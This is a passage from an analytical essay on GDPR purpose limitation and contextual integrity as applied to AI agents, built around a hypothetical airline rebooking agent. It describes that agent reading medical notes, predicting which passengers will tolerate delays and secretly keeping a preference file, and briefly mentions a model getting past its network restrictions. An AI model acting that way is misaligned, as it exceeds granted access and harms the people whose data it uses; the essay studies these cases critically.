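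The first factor listed is the link between the original purpose and the new one, judged by the substance of the purposes and not by the controller's wording. If a government department keeps employees' security clearance certificates so that auditors can confirm the checks took place, it is continuing the original purpose. If a company installs a camera at its entrance for security, then uses the recordings to show that the receptionist spends her time chatting outside, the new purpose is unrelated to the original.

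The context of collection includes the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. In another case, bus drivers must take a breathalyser test before each shift, and their employer secretly uses the test times to find out who arrives late. The drivers have no choice about giving the data and depend on the employer for their jobs, so the assessment must be stricter than for customers who can easily go elsewhere.

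The nature of the data matters because some kinds can do more damage. Article 6(4) mentions criminal records and the special categories, which include data about health, religion and political opinions. The more sensitive the data, the less room there is for a new use. For example, a doctor gives his wife, who runs a travel agency, the details of recently discharged hospital patients, and she offers them "Get Well Quick" holidays. The airline's medical notes are in a special category too.

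When controllers consider the consequences of a new use, they have to count good effects as well as bad ones. Bad effects include people's distress at losing control of their information and their uncertainty when another organisation receives it. If the controller could achieve the same aim in a less harmful way, that counts against the new use.

Safeguards, the fifth factor, can partly make up for weaknesses in the other factors. The GDPR mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The Working Party also lists giving people clearer information and a chance to object.

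The vegetable retailer might want to email its customers offers for organic dairy products, and also to give their names, contact details and purchase history to a business contact who has opened an organic butcher's shop nearby. The Working Party says that both plans need further analysis and may have different outcomes. The dairy offers seem easier to justify because they resemble what the customer already buys, the data stay with the same company, and an unsubscribe link limits the annoyance. The customer doesn't know the butcher and may well be vegetarian, and the retailer can't control how the butcher uses the data, so sharing it without consent should probably not be allowed.

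The test has no weights and no threshold, so two careful controllers can apply it to the same facts and disagree. Software that must answer each request as it arrives cannot apply the test mechanically, as it could apply the formula for a tree of purposes.

### Consent, legislation and research

A controller can skip the compatibility test if people consent to the new purpose, or if the new use rests on an EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as preventing crime. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR, published in 2012, would have allowed incompatible uses whenever the controller had almost any new legal basis, such as a new contract. The Working Party warned that this would erode the whole principle of purpose limitation. It asked legislators to delete the provision and put the Working Party's list of factors for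 judging compatibility into the law. The final Article 6(4) follows that advice closely.

Consent is of limited help when an agent must act quickly. The airline could ask thousands of stranded passengers to agree to a new use of their data, but many would not answer before the seats were gone. Asking everyone beforehand to accept whatever uses the agent might find helpful would not solve this, because consent has to be for specific purposes.

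Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics or for archives in the public interest is not incompatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. The Working Party read "statistics" broadly, to include commercial uses such as website analytics, but it thought the safeguards should prevent anyone from using the results for decisions about particular individuals, even favourable ones. The airline could therefore rely on this rule to count how many passengers accept a late flight, so that it can plan for the next storm, but not to decide which passengers should get the late flight tonight.

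Purpose limitation also stops applying when the data are no longer personal. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered their data for medical research. If the model contains only anonymous data, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which can run it on people who phone to apply for a policy. The GDPR does cover the insurer's use of each applicant's voice, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that organisations should be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Without such a rule, an airline could use anonymised records from one storm to train a model that predicts passengers' patience, then sell the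 model to a hotel chain.

### The Digi judgment

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how close two purposes have to be. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's main internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It ran its tests and corrected the errors, but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed the personal data of about 322,000 people.

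Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000, for violating purpose limitation and storage limitation. Digi challenged the fine in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice whether a controller that collected data for a limited purpose may copy them into a second database.

The two sides disagreed about the copy's purpose. Digi said it wanted to keep subscribers' data available until it had corrected the errors, and that it had collected the data for the same purpose. The authority said the purpose was to run tests and correct errors, which was different from concluding and performing contracts with customers. The copy could therefore need a compatibility test under the authority's description but not under Digi's.

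The Court of Justice accepted that Digi had made the copy to run tests and correct errors, and told the Budapest court to compare that purpose with the original one. It said that the factors in Article 6(4) reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the new processing, and keep the processing within what customers can legitimately expect. Digi's tests seemed to have such a link, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers were paying for. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had hurt anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the Budapest court had to verify this.

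The Court of Justice ruled separately that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi's excuse that it had forgotten to delete it was irrelevant. The copy could therefore be lawful when Digi made it and become unlawful later, even if Digi never used it for another purpose.

The case then went back to Hungary. According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation but upheld the one on storage. In June 2023, the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints for the storage violation and serious security failures, so the finding on purpose had made little difference to the size of Digi's fine.

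Halász also reports that the Budapest court thought a new use might be acceptable if it met even one of the conditions in Article 6(4). This view is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's instruction to consider the criteria together with all the circumstances of the case. It would also let a controller justify a harmful use of medical records merely by encrypting them. The requirement of a close link is a safer guide to whether a new use is acceptable.

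Controllers can rely on Digi when their systems need supporting work that no customer has asked for. Few subscribers think about test databases, but most would expect their provider to repair its servers. An airline could make the same argument if its agent copied bookings into a temporary file to work out new routes. Even if the purpose rule allowed that file, the storage rule would apply to it after the last passenger had flown.

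### Applying and recording the test

In practice, a controller first lists each distinct purpose, then checks whether it is using any data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and then assesses whether that use is compatible. Becker and colleagues set out this sequence for researchers, but any controller can follow it. The GDPR prescribes no form for the assessment, but Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows the principles. A careful company therefore records a dated answer on each factor before the new use begins.

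If the new purpose is judged compatible, the controller has to specify it, add it to the register that Article 30 requires, and inform the people concerned before the new processing starts. It also has to check again which data it needs and for how long, because data that were necessary for the old purpose may be excessive for the new one. The process collections that Basin and colleagues designed could help with the register, but somebody would still have to judge compatibility.

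All this assumes that someone notices a change of purpose before it happens. That is often reasonable in a company, because a new use of data tends to need a budget, a project and a programmer. An agent can start a new use without any of these, and the only sign may be an unusual line in its log.

Enforcement deters less than the text of the law might suggest. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe serious, well-documented failures to enforce data protection law against AI systems that rely on large amounts of data. In Digi's case, a hacker discovered the forgotten database almost 18 months after the company created it.

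### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal keeps the requirement of specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and the general ban on incompatible uses. A comparison of the two texts by Compliance & Risks shows that the rule on research would change. At present, research does not count as an incompatible use. Under the proposal, research, statistics and archiving would count as compatible, "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, by the law firm William Fry, says this would remove doubts about whether researchers need a further compatibility assessment. The proposal would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time.

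EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the definition blurs the line between public-interest research and commercial exploitation of data, so companies could develop and optimise AI under exceptions meant for science. By contrast, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities supported the proposals on research in their joint opinion of February 2026, although they opposed a narrower definition of personal data.

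National governments tried to tighten the wording. In a February draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents them, said that reuse for research should count as compatible if it respected the principle of purpose limitation and the existing safeguards. This is somewhat circular, since compatibility is part of purpose limitation. In another note, the Council suggested defining research by criteria including autonomy and independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. An airline that only wanted to tune its booking agent on passengers' records would struggle to meet that definition.

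The negotiations have been slow. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, notes that EU leaders wanted all such packages agreed before the end of the year. Governments were due to approve a common position that month, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

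White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has a position. Two weeks before the governments' agreement, Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. In early December 2026, controllers therefore still had to follow the existing text. The proposed change to Article 5(1)(b) would make little difference to an airline that kept passengers' preferences on file to sell them future flights, because selling flights is not research.

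## Whether a self-chosen subgoal is a means or a new purpose

The GDPR attaches its duties to purposes, so the airline needs to know whether its agent's subgoals count as purposes. If they all did, the airline would have to specify and assess each one and tell passengers about it before the agent began. No company could do that for an agent that changes its plan every few minutes. If subgoals are only means to the declared purpose, the airline has much less to do, but it might excuse almost anything the agent did by calling it a means.

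### The argument that agents cannot comply

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, argue that purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A controller must fix its purposes by the time it collects the data.
2. An agent invents its steps as it works, so nobody can know them at that point.
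3. Each of these steps has a purpose of its own.
4. The controller therefore cannot state its purposes in time, and cannot follow the rule.

They never quite state that each step has its own purpose, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Fenwick and colleagues give the example of a web crawler with a broad goal such as "map regional market sentiment". The crawler decides which sites and forums to read, so its controller cannot know beforehand whether it will collect personal data. In another of their examples, an agent with access to a fitness tracker begins by counting steps and later infers that the user has burnout or a heart condition. They add that an agent cannot pause mid-task to assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

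The first premise is correct, but the original list of purposes is not final, since the GDPR's compatibility test lets a controller add to it later. India's data protection act is stricter. It has no compatibility test, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a new purpose needs either consent or to be one of the uses the act permits. The argument is therefore stronger in India than in the EU.

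Nobody can know an agent's individual steps in advance, but the kinds of step it may take are much easier to predict. The airline cannot predict which booking its agent will open at 9.40 p.m., but it can predict that an agent with access to medical notes may read them. All five of the agent's subgoals follow from access that the airline gave it. Fenwick and colleagues predict the fitness agent's inferences about health, even though they say that neither its developer nor its user could have done so.

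*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent's purpose cannot grow at all, because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. On this view, if the agent reads too much, the developer failed to restrict its access. The developer is often to blame, but an agent's purpose is different from its permissions. Alice, the bank employee, had permission to read Bob's balance whether she wanted to help him or sell the information. The limits also don't always hold, as OpenAI found when its model got past its network restrictions to submit a contest entry.

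An agent can also pause, because the harness can hold any action until a person or a program has checked it. A person could not weigh the compatibility factors for thousands of actions an hour, but few of those actions raise a question of compatibility. The problems are the cost of review and identifying which actions need it.

The crawler is the hardest case. Its controller has no relationship with the people whose posts it reads, and "market sentiment" gives little idea of which data it needs. The controller could limit the crawler to certain sites or strip out names before storing anything. If no such measure works, the controller may be unable to run the crawler lawfully, but that is not a reason to abandon the rule. Fenwick and colleagues would prefer to rethink the law, but one of their own proposals, replacing static policies with compliance controls that operate while the agent runs,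 would still require a rule to enforce.

### Ends and steps

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that every step has its own purpose. The GDPR requires the controller to state its purposes, and it defines the controller as whoever determines the "purposes and means" of processing, so it treats purposes and means as different things.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, transport and the weather, and buys the tickets. Companies used to give this job to an office assistant or a travel agency. Nobody thought that the assistant acquired a new purpose by looking up the weather, and the AEPD says that the analysis of purpose is the same whether an assistant, an agency or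 an AI agent does the job.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw a similar line between goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. But they warn against treating agents simply as staff, because agents are less predictable and may tolerate very different risks. The AEPD also offers its comparison as a starting point for the analysis. The comparison shows that a plan can change without the purpose changing, but the company still has to check what its particular agent does.

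According to Fenwick and colleagues, some defenders of the current law think a controller can comply by declaring a broad objective at the outset. A purpose that broad would usually be too vague for the GDPR. The airline's instruction to rebook the passengers is better because it specifies the goal but not how to achieve it.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connects steps with ends by asking why a person takes each step. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and he fills the tank with contaminated water to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives the end to which the previous step was a means.

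An auditor can ask what an action in the agent's log was for, and then ask the same about each answer. The agent queried the booking system to see who was on the cancelled flights, so that it could find those passengers seats and rebook them. Rebooking them is the declared purpose, so the query was a means.

But the chain continues, because the airline rebooks people to keep them as customers, and keeps them as customers to make money. Saving their preferences for future bookings also helps to keep them as customers. If the auditor could follow the chain that far, nearly everything the agent might do would count as a means. A subgoal should therefore count as a means only if its chain passes through the declared purpose. The preference file fails this test because it helps to keep customers without helping to rebook them.

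### Steps with ends of their own

Even with this limit, a step can do more than advance the task. It may create a new inference, share data with a new recipient or leave a lasting record. A prediction about a passenger's temperament is new personal data that the airline could use elsewhere. A hotel that receives a guest's details will have its own reasons for using them. A file kept after the task is finished can only be useful for something else.

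None of these signs proves a new purpose. The agent may need to infer, for example, that two adults and a child with the same surname want to sit together. An auditor should treat the signs as reasons to ask what the step achieves beyond the declared purpose. The auditor can imagine that the agent had finished the rebooking without the step. If somebody would still have a reason to want the step, it serves another end as well.

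If a self-chosen subgoal is a means to the declared purpose, the legal test is whether it is necessary for that purpose. If it is a new purpose, the test is generally whether it is compatible with the declared one. Classifying the subgoal does not settle whether it is lawful, because a means can be unnecessary and a new purpose can be compatible.

### What regulators have published about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* calls the ICO the first data protection regulator to address the subject, and notes that the report is not formal guidance. The report concerns the UK's version of the GDPR, and the ICO describes its contents as "early thoughts".

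In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent could do. It also recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. It seems to mean stages such as developing a system and then using it, since it refers readers to its earlier work on the life cycle of generative AI. The recommendation therefore probably doesn't mean that every subgoal needs its own purpose.

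The ICO expects future agents to find new uses for personal information. They may look for information without a person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose. The ICO says organisations should assess whether their agent could infer sensitive facts, such as those about health, even if its task does not involve them. If it could, they need a valid legal ground for this and must tell people, or they can restrict the agent technically. The ICO adds that developers and deployers who lack full control over an agent's behaviour still control whether to deploy it.

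The AEPD's February 2026 document addresses organisations that use agents to process personal data, and excludes people who use them at home. The AEPD calls agents "means" and says that using one is never a purpose in itself, but that agents can add purposes to the processing. Organisations have to ensure that the agent performs only necessary subtasks. This comes close to a test for subgoals, though it leaves open how an organisation should check subtasks that the agent has not yet invented.

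Much of the AEPD's concern is about memory. It wants organisations to keep the memory for each processing activity separate. For example, an agent should not be able to use a password it received for one purpose when a different task requires a login. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that purposes can drift when one agent serves several activities, and that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation.

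On 27 October 2026, the AEPD also published ten recommendations for individual users, including not giving agents permanent authorisations and reviewing what agents remember (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026). *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) highlights the advice about other people's information. A user's contacts and messages contain information about people who never agreed to let an AI system process it, and the user's permission does not cover them.

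On 25 August, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), published guidance on how Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, which differs from the GDPR, applies to organisations and individuals who use agents. Under the ordinance, a purpose is new unless it is the original purpose or directly related to it, and using data for a new purpose requires the person's express and voluntary consent. The PCPD warns of "function creep" when agents combine data from several sources. It tells organisations to state clearly what an agent may use data for and when a human has to oversee it.

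*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is much narrower than its title might suggest. The Commission supervises many global technology companies on behalf of the EU. It is concerned about agents that people connect to their email and private messages, partly because their correspondents are unlikely to know about the agent. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The Commission told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they promised not to.

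The Commission says the issues in its statement are specific to training, so it has not ruled on what an agent may do with messages while carrying out its user's task. Training is also easy to classify as a new purpose rather than a means. If a user asks an agent to find the date of a dinner in her messages, the agent can do so without the provider training a model on them, and the provider would want the model regardless of her request.

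The UK, Spanish and Hong Kong documents all assume that organisations can comply if they design and limit their agents carefully. That is more plausible than the claim that compliance is impossible, but general advice does not settle whether a particular disputed subgoal is a means or a new purpose.

### Controls on each step and oversight of the whole

Legal and technical scholars who want to keep the existing principles disagree about how much more agents require. Navaie argues in *From Rights to Runtime* that agents need controls that enforce existing rights while they run, not a new theory of privacy. Before a tool call leaves the system, a gate would check whether the use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether each piece of data is necessary for that purpose and whether the destination is permitted.

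Navaie's sample program shows how this could work when a travel agent contacts a hotel. The rule for "trip planning" lets the hotel receive the city, dates and room type, removes passport numbers and allows only destinations in the EU. The gate blocks the call if it contains a field the rule doesn't mention, or if there is no rule. This would stop the airline's agent from sending a medical note to a hotel. It would also block a call that included the passenger's name, which the sample rule omits, so the hotel could quote a price but could not hold a room for a specific person. For the agent to book a room, someone would have to add the name to the rule before the storm.

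As with purpose labels in a database, the program cannot check whether the stated purpose is true. It only looks up the matching rule in a table that a person filled in earlier. This is practical, but it leaves the legal judgment about compatibility to whoever wrote the table. A gate on outgoing data would also miss the prediction about patient passengers, because the agent can make and use it without sending it anywhere.

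Navaie proposes a separate remedy for memory. An agent would keep nothing between tasks unless the user opted in, for 30 days in the example, and each item it kept would be labeled with a purpose and an expiry date. If the user deleted an item, the system would also delete it from summaries and from partners' tools. The airline's passengers could then accept or refuse the preference file that had been kept secret.

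Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, also thinks the GDPR is still a suitable baseline, but doubts that data protection can manage agents on its own. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Beduschi says the challenge is to oversee an evolving process, not just explain a single output. As agents become more autonomous, safeguards should shift from human involvement in individual actions to structured, ongoing oversight of the whole system, with the ability to adjust or stop the agent. Organisations would support this with documentation, audits, impact assessments and monitoring.

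These proposals would catch different failures. A gate can stop a single message that contains a medical note. Someone watching the whole system might notice that the same kind of passenger keeps getting the last flight, even though no single booking looks wrong. But overseers usually need several cases to see a pattern, and some damage is hard to undo. Beduschi points out that erasure requests may be difficult to honour once personal data have influenced an agent's evolving decisions.

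### Verdicts on the five subgoals

The following verdicts apply the GDPR to the airline's agent. They are reasoned judgments, and a court might differ on some of the details.

Reading the bookings and contact details of passengers on the cancelled flights is a necessary means, so the agent may do it. Opening other passengers' bookings to look for free seats is also a means, but the agent needs only the number of free seats, not the names of the people in the occupied ones. If the booking system can report free seats, the agent has no good reason to open those bookings. The AEPD gives a similar example in which a company wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list or simply ask the organiser about that employee.

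(b) Reading medical notes to choose seats is also a means, since the agent reads the note to find a suitable seat and finds the seat to rebook the passenger. It is still mostly unlawful, because searching everybody's notes fails the necessity test. Health data also require one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, and usefulness for the task is not one of them. If a passenger asked for help on the cancelled flight and their consent covered help with the journey, the agent may use the note to arrange the same help on the replacement flight. It should not use a note from a holiday two years ago.

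(c) Predicting who will accept a late flight without complaint helps the agent rebook passengers and might also reduce complaints. Rebooking requires the agent to decide who flies last, but it could do that by looking at missed connections or asking for volunteers. The prediction adds only the possible reduction in complaints, which the airline never declared as a purpose. This makes it a new purpose, and probably an incompatible one. Passengers gave their data to buy tickets and would not expect the airline to use it to infer how much inconvenience they will tolerate, and the people it identifies as tolerant are the ones who get the late flights.

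A missed connection affects how urgently a passenger needs a seat, while a patient temperament affects only how much trouble they will cause the airline. That difference matters even though, as the airline could object, any method of allocating seats uses data to put some passengers last. If the decision leaves someone stranded overnight, it may also be significant enough to trigger the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. Those limits could then apply to the whole rebooking, whatever method the agent uses.

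(d) Sending a passenger's details to a hotel's agent is, strictly speaking, for a new purpose, because the airline can rebook the passenger without arranging a room. But the two purposes are closely linked, most stranded passengers would expect the airline to help, and EU law on passenger rights generally requires airlines to offer a room when a cancellation forces an overnight stay. The airline may therefore send the name and arrival time, but not the full customer record, because the hotel does not need it to provide a room. It should also tell passengers which hotel receives their details. Where sending personal data to third parties could seriously affect people, the PCPD also says a human should approve it.

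(e) Saving inferred preferences for future bookings is a new purpose. It is only weakly linked to the rebooking, and the agent inferred the preferences from choices passengers made when they had few options. The airline also told nobody beforehand, so the file is unlawful as the agent created it. The airline could lawfully offer something similar by asking passengers whether they want their preferences saved, showing them the entries and deleting them after a fixed period. It would have to ask before the agent saved anything.

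### Who is the controller when the agent chooses the ends

It is unclear who is responsible for the preference file. Nobody at the airline decided to create it, so the agent seems to be the controller under a literal reading of the GDPR's definition.

Regulators and scholars reject that reading. The PCPD says that agents are not legal persons, and the ICO says that organisations should not treat them as legal entities, even if they would like to blame an agent for errors. Beduschi calls agents sophisticated tools. An agent has no money of its own to pay a fine or compensate a passenger. If there were no controller at all, passengers would have nobody to complain to, and companies would benefit from giving their agents vague instructions. It is more sensible to treat the airline as the controller, because it chose the agent, gave it the access and holds the file. This stretches the meaning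 of "determines", but less than the alternatives do.

A regulator can hold a person responsible for departing from a task. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) describes three domestic helpers who gave lenders their employers' names, addresses and phone numbers when applying for loans. The PCPD found that the helpers had used the data for a new purpose without consent, and sent them warning letters. If an agent did the same, the PCPD could send a warning letter only to the people and organisations behind it.

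Making the airline the controller identifies who is liable for the processing, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that it does not establish whether the agent's action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. Reed and colleagues add that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. An airline would have a poor excuse if it left an agent's memory switched on and never checked it. It might have a better one if the agent did something bizarre despite testing and limits on its access.

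Responsibility is harder to divide if the airline rents its agent from a software company. The AEPD would normally treat the software company as a processor, which handles data on the airline's behalf, just as it would treat a travel agency hired to arrange a business's trips. But if the software company used passengers' records to train its own models, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would be the controller for that use. Navaie therefore recommends recording each party's role at every stage of the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly advises providers to document whether they are a controller, a processor or a joint controller, and stresses that this classification is a legal question, not a technical one.

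Suppose the software company turned memory on by default, the airline never noticed, and the software company doesn't use the file. The airline is probably still the controller, since the file serves its future sales and it could have changed the setting. It would have a better case against being the controller if the software company had hidden the setting or made it impossible to change. Reed and colleagues want regulators to consider such differences. Under their proposal, the company that uses an agent would still be mainly responsible, but developers and suppliers would also answer for risks according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. They argue that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers, who do know the use, may never hear about the weaknesses.

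The hotel is a simpler case. It decides why it needs guests' details, so it is a controller for what its own agent does with them. If the airline's agent also sent the medical note, the airline is responsible for sending it, and the hotel is responsible for anything its agent does with it.

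## Contextual integrity and the information flows an agent chooses

Analysis under the GDPR starts from a controller's purposes and determines which uses of data fit them. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2009), starts from the movement of information between people. This makes an agent easier to police, because software can detect a message to a hotel but not the reason for it.

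On this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its social context, not that it stays secret. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) gives the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about a health problem in confidence, which most people find acceptable. An ambulance driver who repeated this to the patient's employer would violate the norms of health care. Health care, education and friendship are different contexts, each with its own roles, activities and norms, and its own ends, such as people's health.

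### The five parameters

To compare a flow with the norms, an analyst has to describe it by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

Contextual integrity defines senders, recipients and subjects by their roles, because the same person may be both a physician and a neighbour. Datta (2014), in *Privacy through Accountability*, lists confidentiality, consent, notice and reciprocity among the transmission principles. Confidentiality bars the recipient from passing the information on, while reciprocity, which is common between friends, requires information to flow both ways.

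A description that omits a parameter can leave it unclear whether an information flow is appropriate. For example, "The airline sent a passenger's medical note to a doctor" could describe helping a passenger who collapsed at the gate or doing a favour for the doctor of the passenger's insurance company.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results of comparing a flow with the norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, there may be a violation. If no norm covers it, they call the gap a "lacuna". In the last two cases, the analyst must consider who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the ends of the context. A new practice can therefore break an old norm and still be justified. Without this evaluation, a theory that starts from established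 expectations would favour the status quo. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, includes this concern in a lecture on the theory.

### Norms in temporal logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into temporal logic, the kind of logic that De Masellis and colleagues later used for workflows. Nissenbaum was one of the four researchers. Their model contains agents who hold roles in contexts, messages between them, and a record of who knows what about whom. When somebody sends agent p₂ a message m, the record k grows by the contents of the message:

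k′ = k ∪ ({p₂} × content(m))

The model calls a whole history of such states and messages a trace, and the norms determine which traces are acceptable. Positive norms allow a message and negative norms restrict it. In slightly simplified notation, a positive norm for the airline might be:

inrole(p₁, airline) ∧ inrole(p₂, hotel) ∧ inrole(q, passenger) ∧ t ∈ {name, arrival time} ∧ ◆send(q, p₁, accept-room)

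The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time". The formula means that an airline may send a hotel a passenger's name or arrival time if the passenger has already told the airline that they accept a room. Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ is the recipient, q is the subject, t is the type of information, and the last clause is the transmission principle.

A negative norm puts a condition after an arrow:

inrole(p₁, airline) ∧ inrole(p₂, hotel) ∧ inrole(q, passenger) ∧ t ∈ medical → ◆send(q, p₁, consent-medical)

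This means an airline may send a hotel medical information about a passenger only if the passenger has already consented. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm allows each piece of information in it and it breaks no negative norm. The positive norm above covers only names and arrival times, so even with consent, the airline would need another positive norm to send medical information.

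Norms can also refer to the future, for example by requiring the hotel to delete the details after the stay. Barth and colleagues showed that standard procedures for temporal logic can check whether a history complies with such norms. Their logic could express many provisions of US privacy laws on health, finance and children's data. According to Datta, later work with a richer logic covered every disclosure clause in the HIPAA Privacy Rule.

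### Where purpose fits

Neither formula mentions rebooking, because purpose is not one of the five parameters. Researchers have found several places for it.

Many researchers include purpose in the transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, for example, describe a patient who shares medical data with a doctor "for a medical check up". *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses the purpose for which the data was collected as a stand-in for the transmission principle. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats purpose separately. Under its rule, whether a datum may go into a message depends on five facts: its source, the datum, the declared purpose, the destination and the message field that would contain it.

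In both versions, software has to determine whether a message really is for its stated purpose. Datta's account of an audit algorithm called reduce shows how difficult this is. The algorithm uses the log to mark each basic statement in a policy as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as it can and outputs the rest as a "residual policy". It can check conditions about timing automatically, but clauses about purposes and beliefs go into the residual policy, which an auditor has to check by other means. For purposes, Datta turns to the planning models developed with Tschantz and Wing, so the auditor again faces the problem of the physician and the X-ray.

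Purpose also appears in the theory as the ends that a context serves. Health care exists to make people healthy, which helps to justify the norm that doctors keep patients' secrets. The controller does not set these ends, so others can use them to criticise the purpose it declares. *CI Washing Bingo*, a web page on common misuses of the theory, lists treating it as purpose limitation as one of them. The page quotes Nissenbaum's *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* on the legal scholar Fred Cate's point that a duty to specify purposes leaves a glaring loophole unless something limits which purposes are legitimate.

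An airline could exploit that loophole by declaring that it uses purchase histories to find passengers who will tolerate delays. The GDPR partly closes the loophole by requiring purposes to be legitimate and new purposes to be compatible with the original ones. Under contextual integrity, the practice would also be judged by whether it serves the ends of air travel. But people may disagree about what those ends are, and *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a 2023 progress note by Tschantz and Nissenbaum, said that more work was needed on how the purposes of contexts are determined.

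The theory helps bind an agent mainly because it can be used to detect a wrong recipient or a wrong kind of information without knowing the agent's motive. It is much weaker on uses of data that involve no new recipient, such as the prediction about patient passengers. Datta notes that the later logic can also express rules about using information, but a rule that purchase histories may be used only to check refunds would need a purpose clause, which would end up in the residual policy.

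### The hotel's agent, one message at a time

Subgoal (d), in which the airline's agent sends a passenger's details to a hotel's agent, suits the theory better. If the passenger has accepted a room and the airline sends only a name and an arrival time, the flow conforms to what most travellers would expect. Changing one parameter at a time gives different results:

| Change to the message | Parameter | Likely verdict |
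|---|---|---|
| The agent attaches the medical note | Type of information | Breach, unless the passenger wanted the hotel to know |
| A tour company gets a copy | Recipient | Breach |
| The hotel may use the details for advertising | Transmission principle | Breach |
| The agent includes a relative on the same booking who has already gone home | Subject | Breach |

These verdicts match those under the GDPR, but the analyst reached them without deciding whether finding a room was a means or a new purpose.

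Roles need to be assigned carefully when software acts for both sides. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that researchers often treat an agent as a sender without specifying its role. The airline's agent does the job of the airline's staff, so "airline" is a reasonable description. The hotel's agent may belong to a software company that runs the bookings of 50 hotels and keeps all their guests' details in one memory. Calling the recipient "hotel" would then hide the most important fact, which is that the guest's details go to a company that stores them with those of the other hotels' guests.

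### What the hotel already knows

Whether a message is appropriate can depend on the other messages the hotel receives. Suppose the airline's agent sends the hotel a list of guests, then asks for a fridge to store one guest's insulin, without giving a name. An hour later, it asks the hotel to put Ms Okafor in the room with the fridge. The hotel can now infer that she probably has diabetes, although no single message revealed this.

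The 2006 logic can handle this case because it records what each agent knows and allows norms that depend on earlier messages. The airline could forbid the third message once the second has been sent, but somebody would have to think of that combination before the storm. Thirty kinds of information make 435 pairs, and some disclosures require combining three or more pieces.

A message can also be harmless because the recipient already knows what it implies. If Ms Okafor is a regular guest who told the hotel about her diabetes years ago, the request for the fridge reveals nothing new.

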